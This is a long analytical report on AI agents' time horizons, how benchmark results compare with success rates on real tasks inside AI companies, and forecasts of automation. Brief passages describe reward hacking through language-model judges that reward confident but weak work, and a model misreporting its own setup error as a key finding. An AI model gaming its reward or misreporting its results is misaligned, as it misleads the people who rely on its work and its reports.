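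Evidence is mixed on whether more time would help newer agents. Many failed runs in SWE-Marathon had run out of time, so more hours might have helped. In Multi-step SWE, successful and failed sessions by the same model on the same step lasted about equally long, with a typical ratio of 1.05. Zeng and colleagues conclude that an agent's judgement of when it has finished limits it more than the time limit does. They can't say whether a larger budget would help, because the failing agents rarely used up the one they had.

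## Tasks without a clear test

Agents on Multi-step SWE often stopped before their work was correct, but hidden tests could detect the errors. Much of what developers and researchers do has no such test, such as choosing the next experiment or deciding whether a design will still suit the company in two years. This work is *open-ended*, meaning that nobody has fully specified its goal, method or standard of quality in advance.

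### Length and open-endedness

A task can be long without being open-ended, like the C compiler. Translating a payroll program from Java into Rust over a week isn't open-ended either, if the company has a test for every wage and tax rule. Choosing which experiment to run next might take a researcher only half an hour, but no test can show that the choice was good.

| | Tests can settle the result | No quick test exists |
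|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | Write a function that says whether a year is a leap year | Choose which experiment to run next |
| A week or more | Translate the payroll program | Make sign-up less confusing for new customers |

Nearly all the time horizons in this report are for tasks like those in the left-hand column. A model with a time horizon of one working week might translate the payroll program and still choose a poor experiment.

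A task can leave the method open and still be easy to test. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, competitors may use any method, and the shortest training time wins. A task lacks a clear test when people disagree about what a good result is, as they might over a sign-up page, or when the result comes too late. For example, everyone may agree that a new database should handle the traffic it will get in two years, but the only sure way to check is to wait. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work in which success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Lee adds that real tasks often involve other people, who may want different things.

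Open-ended tasks are also hard to measure by how long they take a person. A person writing the leap-year function stops when the tests pass, so the task has a definite length. Someone redesigning the sign-up page stops when they are satisfied or the money runs out. One designer might take a day and another a month, and both would say they had finished. The length of the redesign depends on the standard of quality, so it isn't definite until someone sets one.

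### How METR's tasks differ from real ones

Kwa and colleagues listed five differences between their tasks and real work, which Witkin reproduces with some cuts. Each of them probably makes the measured horizon too long:

| Feature of METR's tasks | Why it may lengthen the horizon |
|---|---|
| Software scores every task | Answers need a fixed format, and few tasks call for judgements of value |
| No other agents take part | The agent never has to coordinate or compete |
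| Resource limits are loose | The agent can waste computing time or money at no cost |
| Single mistakes do little harm | The agent can break something and repair it |
| The environment stays still | Nobody else changes the code while the agent works |

How much each feature affects the horizon depends on its effect on people as well as on models. An engineer changing a bank's live payment system might spend a day checking a change that took ten minutes to write. If METR added such a task, it would list the length as a day. An agent would be more likely to fail it than a ten-minute task, but the same is true of any task that takes a day. The horizon would shrink only if the need for care lowered the agent's success by more than expected from the extra length.

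Automatic scoring and the absence of other people can also make a task harder for the agent. In the scikit-learn task described earlier, the developers had agreed on a particular warning message. The agent, working alone, had no way to learn what it was, though a colleague could easily have told it.

METR had practical reasons for some of these choices. Tasks that punish a single error make human baselines more expensive, because more of the paid attempts fail. Tasks that noticeably require the agent to use a limited resource efficiently are also rare in the suite, with none among the 66 shortest tasks and few among the 97 from HCAST.

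Kwa and colleagues broke the differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and scored every task that takes people at least a minute. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been METR's main result because those tasks are closer to real work. But the newest of those models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so the figure is out of date. If messier tasks tend to be longer, the figure also partly reflects their length. Isolating the effect of messiness would require comparing messy and tidy tasks of the same length.

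### METR's tests of judgement

METR has since tested judgement directly. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues covered abilities that could speed up AI research, much of which consists of deciding what is worth doing. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, one of the new tasks asked models to design evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do. METR's researchers scored the designs.

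Designing an evaluation is difficult, and running its code doesn't show whether the design is good. The designer has to choose an ability worth measuring, write tasks that depend on that ability and little else, and prevent cheating. A design can look professional and still be worthless because every model would pass it or a high score would have no clear meaning. An experienced researcher may see these flaws within minutes, but an automatic check for them would be hard to write.

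METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements probably refer to different standards, since a design could meet METR's minimum standard and still add nothing to what its researchers already have. If so, the models have improved considerably in a year but have not yet saved METR any work.

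The finding that no design was useful is also hard to interpret because the article doesn't give the number of designs METR's staff scored. If they scored 20 and found none useful, the true share of useful designs could be as high as 14%, the usual upper 95% confidence limit. If they scored 100, it could be as high as 3%. A team that can generate designs with little effort might accept one useful design in ten, as long as finding it takes no longer than coming up with one themselves.

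In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings. METR (2026) had used the dataset in September for one of five tasks that tested, before Opus 5.5 was released, whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. Another of the five was a constrained version of the contest to train a small language model quickly, so METR was already testing research skills both with and without a clear measure of success.

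Testing models against existing ratings is cheaper than having staff score new designs, because researchers can reuse the ratings for every model. But the ratings become the standard, so a model that noticed a flaw the raters had missed would lose credit for it. This matters little while models are clearly worse than people, but it would make the test unreliable as they approached the raters' level.

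Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but he said much more work was needed. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the project, which began when Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his job. AI failed all of Ho's tasks, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

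The larger version covers five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch AI grades the results against a *rubric*, a list of the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the six models tested, with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. On every task, the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

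In one pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The mistake was small and easy to fix, but GPT-6 Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. That conclusion was wrong, yet the work would have passed a test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report.

Another task was to design a graphic, given many examples of Epoch AI's style. Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a human designer produced a clean, simple one. A chart can fail in this way even if no single element is wrong. The designer had learned from the examples what to leave out, which is hard to write down as a rule. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern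 from examples.

Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all fell short of the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

This result partly reflects how Epoch AI chooses its tasks. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, models will always fall short on the remaining ones, however much they improve. A count of the tasks removed each year would therefore be a useful addition to the scores.

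The test also covers only one organisation, whose staff know exactly what they want. A client with looser standards might accept work that Epoch AI sends back. But the kinds of failure seen in the test are a serious problem for any employer, because somebody has to notice them. If a rubric has 20 items and the output meets 13, a reviewer who doesn't know which seven it fails has to check all 20.

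### Training on checkable work

A common explanation for the gap is that AI companies can train models more easily on tasks with an automatic check. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt. For a coding task, software can run the tests on a thousand attempts quickly and at little cost.

When the task is to choose an experiment, someone would have to judge each proposal. If an expert took 20 minutes for each, a thousand proposals would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Running the experiments would be a better check, but it would usually cost far more, and a good choice can still produce a disappointing result by chance. Experts also disagree, so one might give a proposal a high reward and another a low one.

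A company could use a language model as the judge instead, which is fast and cheap. But training would then reinforce whatever the judge scores highly, including confident writing that hides a weak idea. This form of reward hacking is harder to detect than a program that returns memorised answers, because there is no correct answer to compare with.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some evidence for the training explanation. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks that are harder to verify. Progress did not accelerate in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of set-up.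 It had only about a year of earlier data for this benchmark, so it could easily have missed a change.

Software can score results on WeirdML V2, so checkability alone would not explain slower progress there. If progress has been slower, the more likely reason is what companies chose to train on. Checkable tasks are easier to train on, but a company still has to choose to train on them. A company might also narrow the gap on open-ended work by paying for enough expert judgement or finding a better way to check the work.

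Benchmarks also make the gap harder to see. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that researchers who need software to mark each attempt as a success or failure will tend to choose clear-cut tasks. Average scores would then overstate how well models do ordinary work, even if companies trained models equally on all kinds of tasks.

Some of the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks may also come from stricter marking of the open-ended ones. Automatic tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, while a human expert can reject work for any reason. In METR's study of code review, maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests. A gap caused by stricter marking would remain even if training had improved both kinds of skill equally.

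### Slow improvement or a high threshold

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that models' judgement about research ideas and experiments may also be improving steadily without anyone noticing. A researcher who asks a model for an experiment usually wants to know whether it is good enough to run. If several generations of models fall short, the researcher sees only failures, even if each generation comes closer. Once a model passes the threshold, the ability seems to appear suddenly. The post compares this with benchmarks whose scoring makes smooth improvement look like a jump.

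An invented example shows how hard it can be to tell this from slow progress. Suppose METR's staff scored each evaluation design out of 100 and accepted those with at least 70. The designs from each generation of models vary around an average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average starts at 40 and rises 10 points per generation in one case, but only 5 in the other.

| Generation | Average mark, fast improvement | Designs accepted | Average mark, slow improvement | Designs accepted |
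|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.1% | 40 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 2% | 45 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 60 | 16% | 50 | 2% |
| 4 | 70 | 50% | 55 | 7% |
| 5 | 80 | 84% | 60 | 16% |

If staff marked 20 designs from the second generation, they would probably accept none, whether improvement was fast (a 63% chance) or slow (88%). A result of zero would therefore be almost no help in telling the two cases apart. The average mark is much more informative, because the two averages are 5 points apart and the standard error with 20 designs is about 2.2 points.

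METR's change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar in one year, and Epoch AI's removal of its chart-making task, both fit fast improvement towards a threshold better than no improvement. But two comparisons a year apart aren't enough to estimate a rate of improvement, and making a basic chart is one of the more clearly defined jobs that Epoch AI's staff do. The argument about thresholds also doesn't imply that models will reach any particular one. A model's designs could improve and then level off at 65.

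To get better evidence, researchers would need to record the quality of open-ended work as well as whether they accepted it. Graders may also become harder to impress as models improve, which would hide progress. To avoid this, researchers could keep designs from old models, mix them with designs from new models and from people, and have the same graders mark them all without knowing where each came from. They could also use the human designs to measure how strict the graders are, as METR did with human-written patches in its study of code review.

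Measurements over several years could show whether models' judgement is only delayed or is improving more slowly than their performance on checkable tasks. If it is only delayed, models should reach each level of quality on open-ended tasks a roughly constant time after they reach the corresponding level on checkable ones. If it is improving more slowly, the delay will keep growing. Matching levels across the two kinds of task would be harder than measuring them, because debugging and planning have no common scale of quality. Researchers could use the results of people with different amounts of experience as a scale, and ask when models match a new graduate and then a senior engineer at each kind of work.

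Testing the training explanation would require changing how models are trained. For example, a company could develop a reliable automatic check for one kind of open-ended work, train a model with it, and compare the model's improvement on that work with its improvement on similar work it wasn't trained on. If the model improved a lot on the trained work alone, that would show that the lack of a check had held it back. If it improved equally on both, the skills would seem to transfer, and the gap might close without a check for every task.

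Records of real work also provide evidence because they include the vague requests and changing goals that benchmarks leave out. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite, though people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

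## Success by task length inside AI companies

OpenAI was the first company to publish detailed success rates, by task length, for work its own staff gave to coding agents. The tasks come from researchers' daily work, so some are ambiguous or impossible, and many presumably involve internal software that no benchmark contains.

### How OpenAI judged the tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers January to July. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify its employees' sessions with coding agents. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to complete them, and counted a success or failure only where it could find evidence of the outcome. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 people.

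A success rate near 50% based on only 50 sessions would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction. The tasks OpenAI dropped could matter more. If a fifth of all tasks had an unclear outcome and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The unclear cases are probably the more open-ended requests, on which agents tend to do worse, so the published rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

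Over the six months before the report, a person also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. An intervention might rescue a stuck agent or only add a detail the researcher had forgotten to mention.

In the same report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition allows human direction, a system can meet it and still fail most day-long tasks when working without human help.

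### Rates by length

On 18 November OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), with data up to October. This time the headline rates count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This is closer to METR's rule, under which agents get no help during a run. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

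METR's logistic formula has two adjustable numbers, so two bands are just enough to calculate a rough curve for each month. The calculation below treats every task as if its length were the geometric midpoint of its band, which is 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter band and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer one.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (extrapolated) | 63% | 73% |
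| 2 to 4 hours (OpenAI's figure) | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours (OpenAI's figure) | 13% | 35% |
| 8 to 16 hours (extrapolated) | 7% | 25% |
| 50% horizon (calculated) | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon (calculated) | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon for October is fairly reliable because it is close to the shorter band of task lengths. The 80% horizon is not reliable, because it is about a tenth as long as the tasks in OpenAI's figures. If agents had completed 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would be 28 minutes.

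OpenAI's agents succeeded far less often than models do on METR's tasks of the same listed length. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, gives it about a 70% chance of success at 2 hours 50 minutes and 61% at 5 hours 40 minutes. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded 23% and 13% of the time at those lengths. They ran on OpenAI's own models, but the two companies' models differed much too little that spring to explain the gap.

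### Rates by kind of work

The November report also breaks down success by the kind of work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026) and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) give several rates from it besides the three in OpenAI's summary:

| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed unaided |
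|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. It has to be fast and reliable, and it usually has to fit into a large existing system, so a change that works can still be unacceptable.

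Programming is near the bottom of this table, even though models do better on coding benchmarks than on tasks that need judgement. Part of the reason may be that programming tasks are longer. Checking on a training run could take a person ten minutes, while changing the serving system could take days. It may also be easier for an answer to count as correct on other tasks. If most training runs are healthy, an agent that reports no problems will usually be right, even if it would miss a subtle fault. Colleagues can also accept a mediocre summary, whereas code that crashes is plainly wrong.

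Because of this spread, OpenAI's rates by length also depend on which kinds of work people delegate. Suppose that a tenth of the two-to-four-hour requests in one month were for monitoring and the rest were for serving code, and that agents succeeded at the rates in the table. The overall rate would be 30%. If monitoring grew to four-tenths of the requests, the overall rate would rise to 47%, even though the agents hadn't improved. A shift that large is unlikely in seven months, but OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may account for part of the rise.

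Researchers still rely on agents despite these rates. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers told OpenAI that they would rather work with its latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer assisted by a 2024 model. An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if it is quick and the researcher can tell when it has failed.

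### Google's figures

Google published a similar chart in October in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model. The report assesses whether AI is speeding up AI research to a dangerous degree. It concludes that AI is automating some parts of the work, with people still involved, but is not significantly speeding up the research from end to end.

The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that Google's agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, but it includes an upward adjustment, and the two companies may classify tasks differently, so the gap is not good evidence that Google's agents are weaker.

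### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam's essay, published in November, sets both figures against what benchmarks would predict. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the task length at which agents inside the company succeeded 80% of the time. For OpenAI, Naam raised this length to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, which gave about 16 minutes.
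2. Estimate the 80% horizon that METR would have measured for the same models. METR hasn't published one for most recent models, so Naam uses their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, every five extra points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon.
3. Divide the benchmark estimate by the company figure. The result is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

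Multiplying back gives benchmark estimates of about 8 hours 50 minutes for OpenAI's models and 6 hours 10 minutes for Google's. Naam also compares the company data with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI quickly automates programming and then AI research. By this measure, the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times too long.

OpenAI's rates for the two longer bands give almost the same 80% horizon as Naam's, 16 minutes, though the calculation is so sensitive that some of this agreement must be luck. The gap between reported and calculated horizons is also large at the 50% level, where extrapolation is less of a problem. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about a working week, 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated from OpenAI's October rates.

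### How much of the gap has an ordinary explanation

#### Insiders and newcomers

METR measures a task's length by how long a newcomer would need to complete it. If OpenAI's bands describe how long its own researchers would need, the same task is much shorter on OpenAI's scale than on METR's.

Naam allows for this and cites a gap of up to ten times between experts and newcomers. That would still leave a factor of three at OpenAI and four at Google. In the METR comparison closest in length to Naam's 16 minutes, the contractor took 5.7 times as long as the maintainer. Dividing by 5.7 reduces the OpenAI gap from a factor of 33 to about 6.

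This explanation works less well for longer tasks, because getting to know the code seems to take a newcomer a roughly fixed time (76 and 93 minutes in two of METR's comparisons). An extra hour and a half makes a 16-minute task more than six times as long, but a task of 2 hours 13 minutes only 1.7 times as long. Adjusting for this would shrink the gap at the 50% level from a factor of 18 to about 11. The time needed to learn a company's code probably grows somewhat with the size of the task, so the true figure may be lower.

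It is also unclear whose time OpenAI's bands measure, because OpenAI describes them as the estimated time a human would take. If the classifier estimated the time for an ordinary engineer rather than the researcher who made the request, the researcher's status as an insider explains little of the gap.

#### An extrapolated benchmark figure

METR did not measure the 8 hours 50 minutes that Naam uses for OpenAI's models. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using four hours instead would reduce the OpenAI gap from 33 to 15, but that would be unfair in the other direction, because OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October.

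The rule of five points per doubling also gets less reliable at the top of the scale. It is based on models whose horizons METR could measure, and the estimates for the strongest of them are very uncertain. If the rule overestimates a model's horizon by one doubling, the gap comes out twice as large as it should be.

Dividing 33 by 5.7 for insider knowledge and by 2.2 for extrapolation leaves a factor of about 2.6. This is the generous case, which applies both corrections in full.

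#### Vague and impossible requests

Benchmarks are supposed to contain only tasks that someone can finish, but researchers may ask an agent for something that can't work or leave out a fact it has no way of finding. These requests have a large effect on the 80% horizon because even a perfect agent would fail them.

On the curve calculated from OpenAI's October rates, the 80% horizon is 16 minutes. If 5% of the requests were impossible, the 80% horizon for the rest would be 23 minutes, and if 10% were impossible, 32 minutes. Unnecessary interventions also lower the measured horizon, because when a researcher sends an extra instruction to an agent that was about to succeed, the task no longer counts as an unaided success.

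Naam already corrected the OpenAI figure for ambiguous and unsolvable requests, so their effect can't be deducted again in full. Naam reports that uncertainty in the correction doesn't change the overall conclusions much. The Google figure appears to have no such correction, so some of its 41-fold gap probably comes from requests that no agent could have completed.

#### Errors in the estimated lengths

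OpenAI groups tasks by estimated length, and random errors in such estimates make success appear to fall more slowly with task length than it does. When METR corrected for these errors in its own data, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 rose by less than a tenth. The errors therefore probably explain little of OpenAI's results, unless its classifier estimates task lengths much less accurately than METR's staff do.

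A consistent error would matter more. If the classifier estimated every task at half its true length, the real horizon would be twice as long and the OpenAI gap would fall to about 17. If it estimated every task at double its true length, the gap would rise to 66. Language models could easily be biased in either direction when they guess how long a person would take. OpenAI could measure the bias by timing some of its researchers on a sample of tasks.

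#### What staff choose to delegate

People choose which tasks to delegate, so their requests are not a random sample of their work. A researcher who knows that agents are bad at serving code may write it without one, which makes the remaining requests easier than the work as a whole. In that case the real gap would be larger than 33. But researchers may also do the easy half-hour jobs themselves, because explaining them takes nearly as long, and delegate the ones they are stuck on. That would make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's data contain only delegated tasks, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

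#### What remains

Insider knowledge and extrapolation together could plausibly cut the gap at OpenAI from 33 to about 3 at the 80% level, but the gap of 18 at the 50% level is harder to explain. Impossible requests also affect it less, since failing an extra 5% of tasks moves a 50% horizon much less than an 80% horizon. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from differences METR has listed between its tasks and real work. The breakdown by kind of work supports this, since success rates are lowest for code that has to fit into a large system.

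METR had expected a gap like this. It wrote that horizons across all economically valuable tasks would range over several orders of magnitude, and a 33-fold gap is one and a half orders of magnitude. The company data are therefore compatible with METR's measurements of its own tasks, but a reader who takes "a working week" to mean a week of ordinary work at an AI company will be badly mistaken.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania uses Naam's chart in an argument about timelines. A critic had told him that METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth and therefore point to very powerful AI soon. Hanania replies that such graphs can mislead. A constant gap would not answer the critic, because a horizon that starts 33 times lower and doubles at the same pace reaches any given length only five doublings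 later. The critic's argument would be weaker if the horizon on real work also grew more slowly.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam argues that between June and October, the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

OpenAI's rates for March and October allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The company's internal version of the Epoch index rose at 16.4 points a year, or nearly 10 points in seven months. At five points per doubling, horizons should have grown almost fourfold. The calculated 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, and the calculated 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold.

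The slow growth at 80% therefore seems real in OpenAI's data, but impossible requests could produce it even if the agents were improving quickly. Suppose 15% of requests could never succeed. To reach 80% overall, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others. A better model would then improve mostly on long tasks, where many failures are avoidable, and very little on short ones. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but a small error in it would still change the trend a lot. METR's own figures showed the same pattern between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, although its tasks included no impossible requests.

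The growth at 50% is better evidence, and it is only moderately slower than the benchmark trend of one doubling every three to four months. Changes in what researchers delegate could make the measured growth too low or too high. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level tasks than before. If the requests within each band also became harder, because people trusted the agents with more, the agents improved faster than the rates suggest. If researchers learned which requests tend to fail and stopped making them, the agents improved more slowly than the rates suggest.

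Researchers were also supervising more agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of them had run at least four at the same time. Someone watching four agents has less time to step in when the agents don't need it, so more tasks may have finished without an intervention.

OpenAI could separate these effects by saving a few hundred requests from March, with copies of the code as it stood then, and giving them to each new model. Because the requests would stay the same, any rise in the success rate would have to come from the agents. The test would not cover kinds of work that researchers began delegating later, but it would show whether real tasks of a given length are getting easier for agents as quickly as benchmark tasks are.

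## What the curves imply for near-term automation

Forecasters who expect AI to automate software work soon often argue from rising time horizons. The argument needs four premises:

1. The time horizon keeps doubling at about its recent pace.
2. A model that can finish a benchmark task of a given length can also finish real work of that length.
3. Success on 50% or 80% of such tasks is enough to be useful.
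4. Software jobs divide into tasks that a person can hand over to an agent.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a weakness in any of them could delay automation or leave more of the work to people.

### A one-month horizon

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is 40 hours, so reaching one month requires 2.06 doublings. That would take 7.4 months at the 3.6 months per doubling that Faisal reports, or 14.4 months at the seven months per doubling of METR's original trend. If the starting point is GPT-6 Astra's release in about September 2026, a model with a one-month horizon would appear in spring 2027 on the faster trend and in November 2027 on the slower one.

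If the true starting horizon was 20 hours, each date slips by one doubling time, to August 2027 and June 2028. Requiring a higher success rate delays the dates more. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is about four hours, and it would need 5.4 doublings to reach a month. It would get there in spring 2028 on the faster trend and late 2029 on the slower one.

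Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, which they call *superexponential* growth. This hardly matters for a one-month horizon because it is only two doublings away. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the wait for a one-month horizon would shrink from 7.4 months to about 7. The wait for a horizon of a working year (2,000 hours) would shrink from 20 months to 16.

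### Reasons for the trend to speed up or slow down

The best evidence for faster growth comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, better models will help build the next ones sooner, and the doubling time could keep shrinking.

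METR's main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam's explanation is that much of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from catching up with its rivals. METR's time-horizon trend follows the best models from any company, so 1.4 is probably the better guide to how much that trend might speed up.

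METR acknowledges other weaknesses, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considers those answers very weak evidence.

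Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

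METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If so, the faster pace can last only as long as spending keeps growing as quickly. METR is confident that the computing power used to train models did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but companies also spend on experiments, data and staff.

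Reinforcement learning may be another temporary boost. If it uses 1% of the computing power in a training run, a company can do ten times as much of it while increasing the total by only 9%. Once it uses half of the computing power, another tenfold increase makes the whole run use 5.5 times as much. Companies can scale up reinforcement learning with little extra computing power only once, though they may also find more efficient methods.

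Companies or governments could deliberately slow development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to do so, to give safety measures time to catch up.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have already tried to extrapolate these curves, and some of their predictions are now old enough to check.

| Forecast | When made | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
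| Seven-month doubling, continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 40-hour horizon in spring 2028 | Reported for a model released about September 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 27 minutes then; 4 hours in April 2026 |
| Ryan Greenblatt's fast case | Before August 2025 | 8-hour horizon by August 2025 | 2 h 17 min then; 12 hours in February 2026 |
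| Ajeya Cotra | 14 January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 | About 40 hours by November |
| Ajeya Cotra, revised | A few weeks later | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November |

The date in the first row is calculated from METR's seven-month doubling trend. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that Kwa and colleagues expected month-long tasks to come within reach between 2027 and 2031. The current pace points to the early end of that range.

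*AI 2027* forecasts time horizons with a superexponential curve. In August 2025, commenters on tdo's post noted that GPT-5 had fallen well below it. *AI 2027* also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, and the best model had about 75%. But many of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, so this was a poor test of the forecast. At the end of 2025 the horizon forecast was too high by a factor of nine, yet Claude Mythos Preview reached the predicted level only about four months late. By November 2026 the curve was far ahead again, at tasks that take people months, while Naam's highest benchmark estimate of the 80% horizon was under nine hours.

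Greenblatt had described the eight-hour horizon as what very fast progress might look like, not as a central estimate. AI reached it six months after the date in that scenario.

Cotra explained the revision on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). The longest horizon in January was about five hours, and the established trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Then Claude Opus 4.6 came out, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra concluded that agents were unlikely to still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. The January forecast turned out to be too low, but the outcome was at the edge of its range. The revised forecast still looks much too high,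 though METR may yet measure a stronger model.

Forecasters therefore forecast both too high and too low, and those who updated on the newest model sometimes overcorrected. An error in the horizon often means a much smaller error in the date. If growth continues at 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon forecast that is too high by a factor of 2.5 is less than five months early.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

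Much of the gap between benchmarks and real work appears in the OpenAI success rates discussed above, which imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026. From there, a one-month horizon is 6.2 doublings away:

| Doubling time | One-month horizon on METR's tasks | One-month horizon on tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate |
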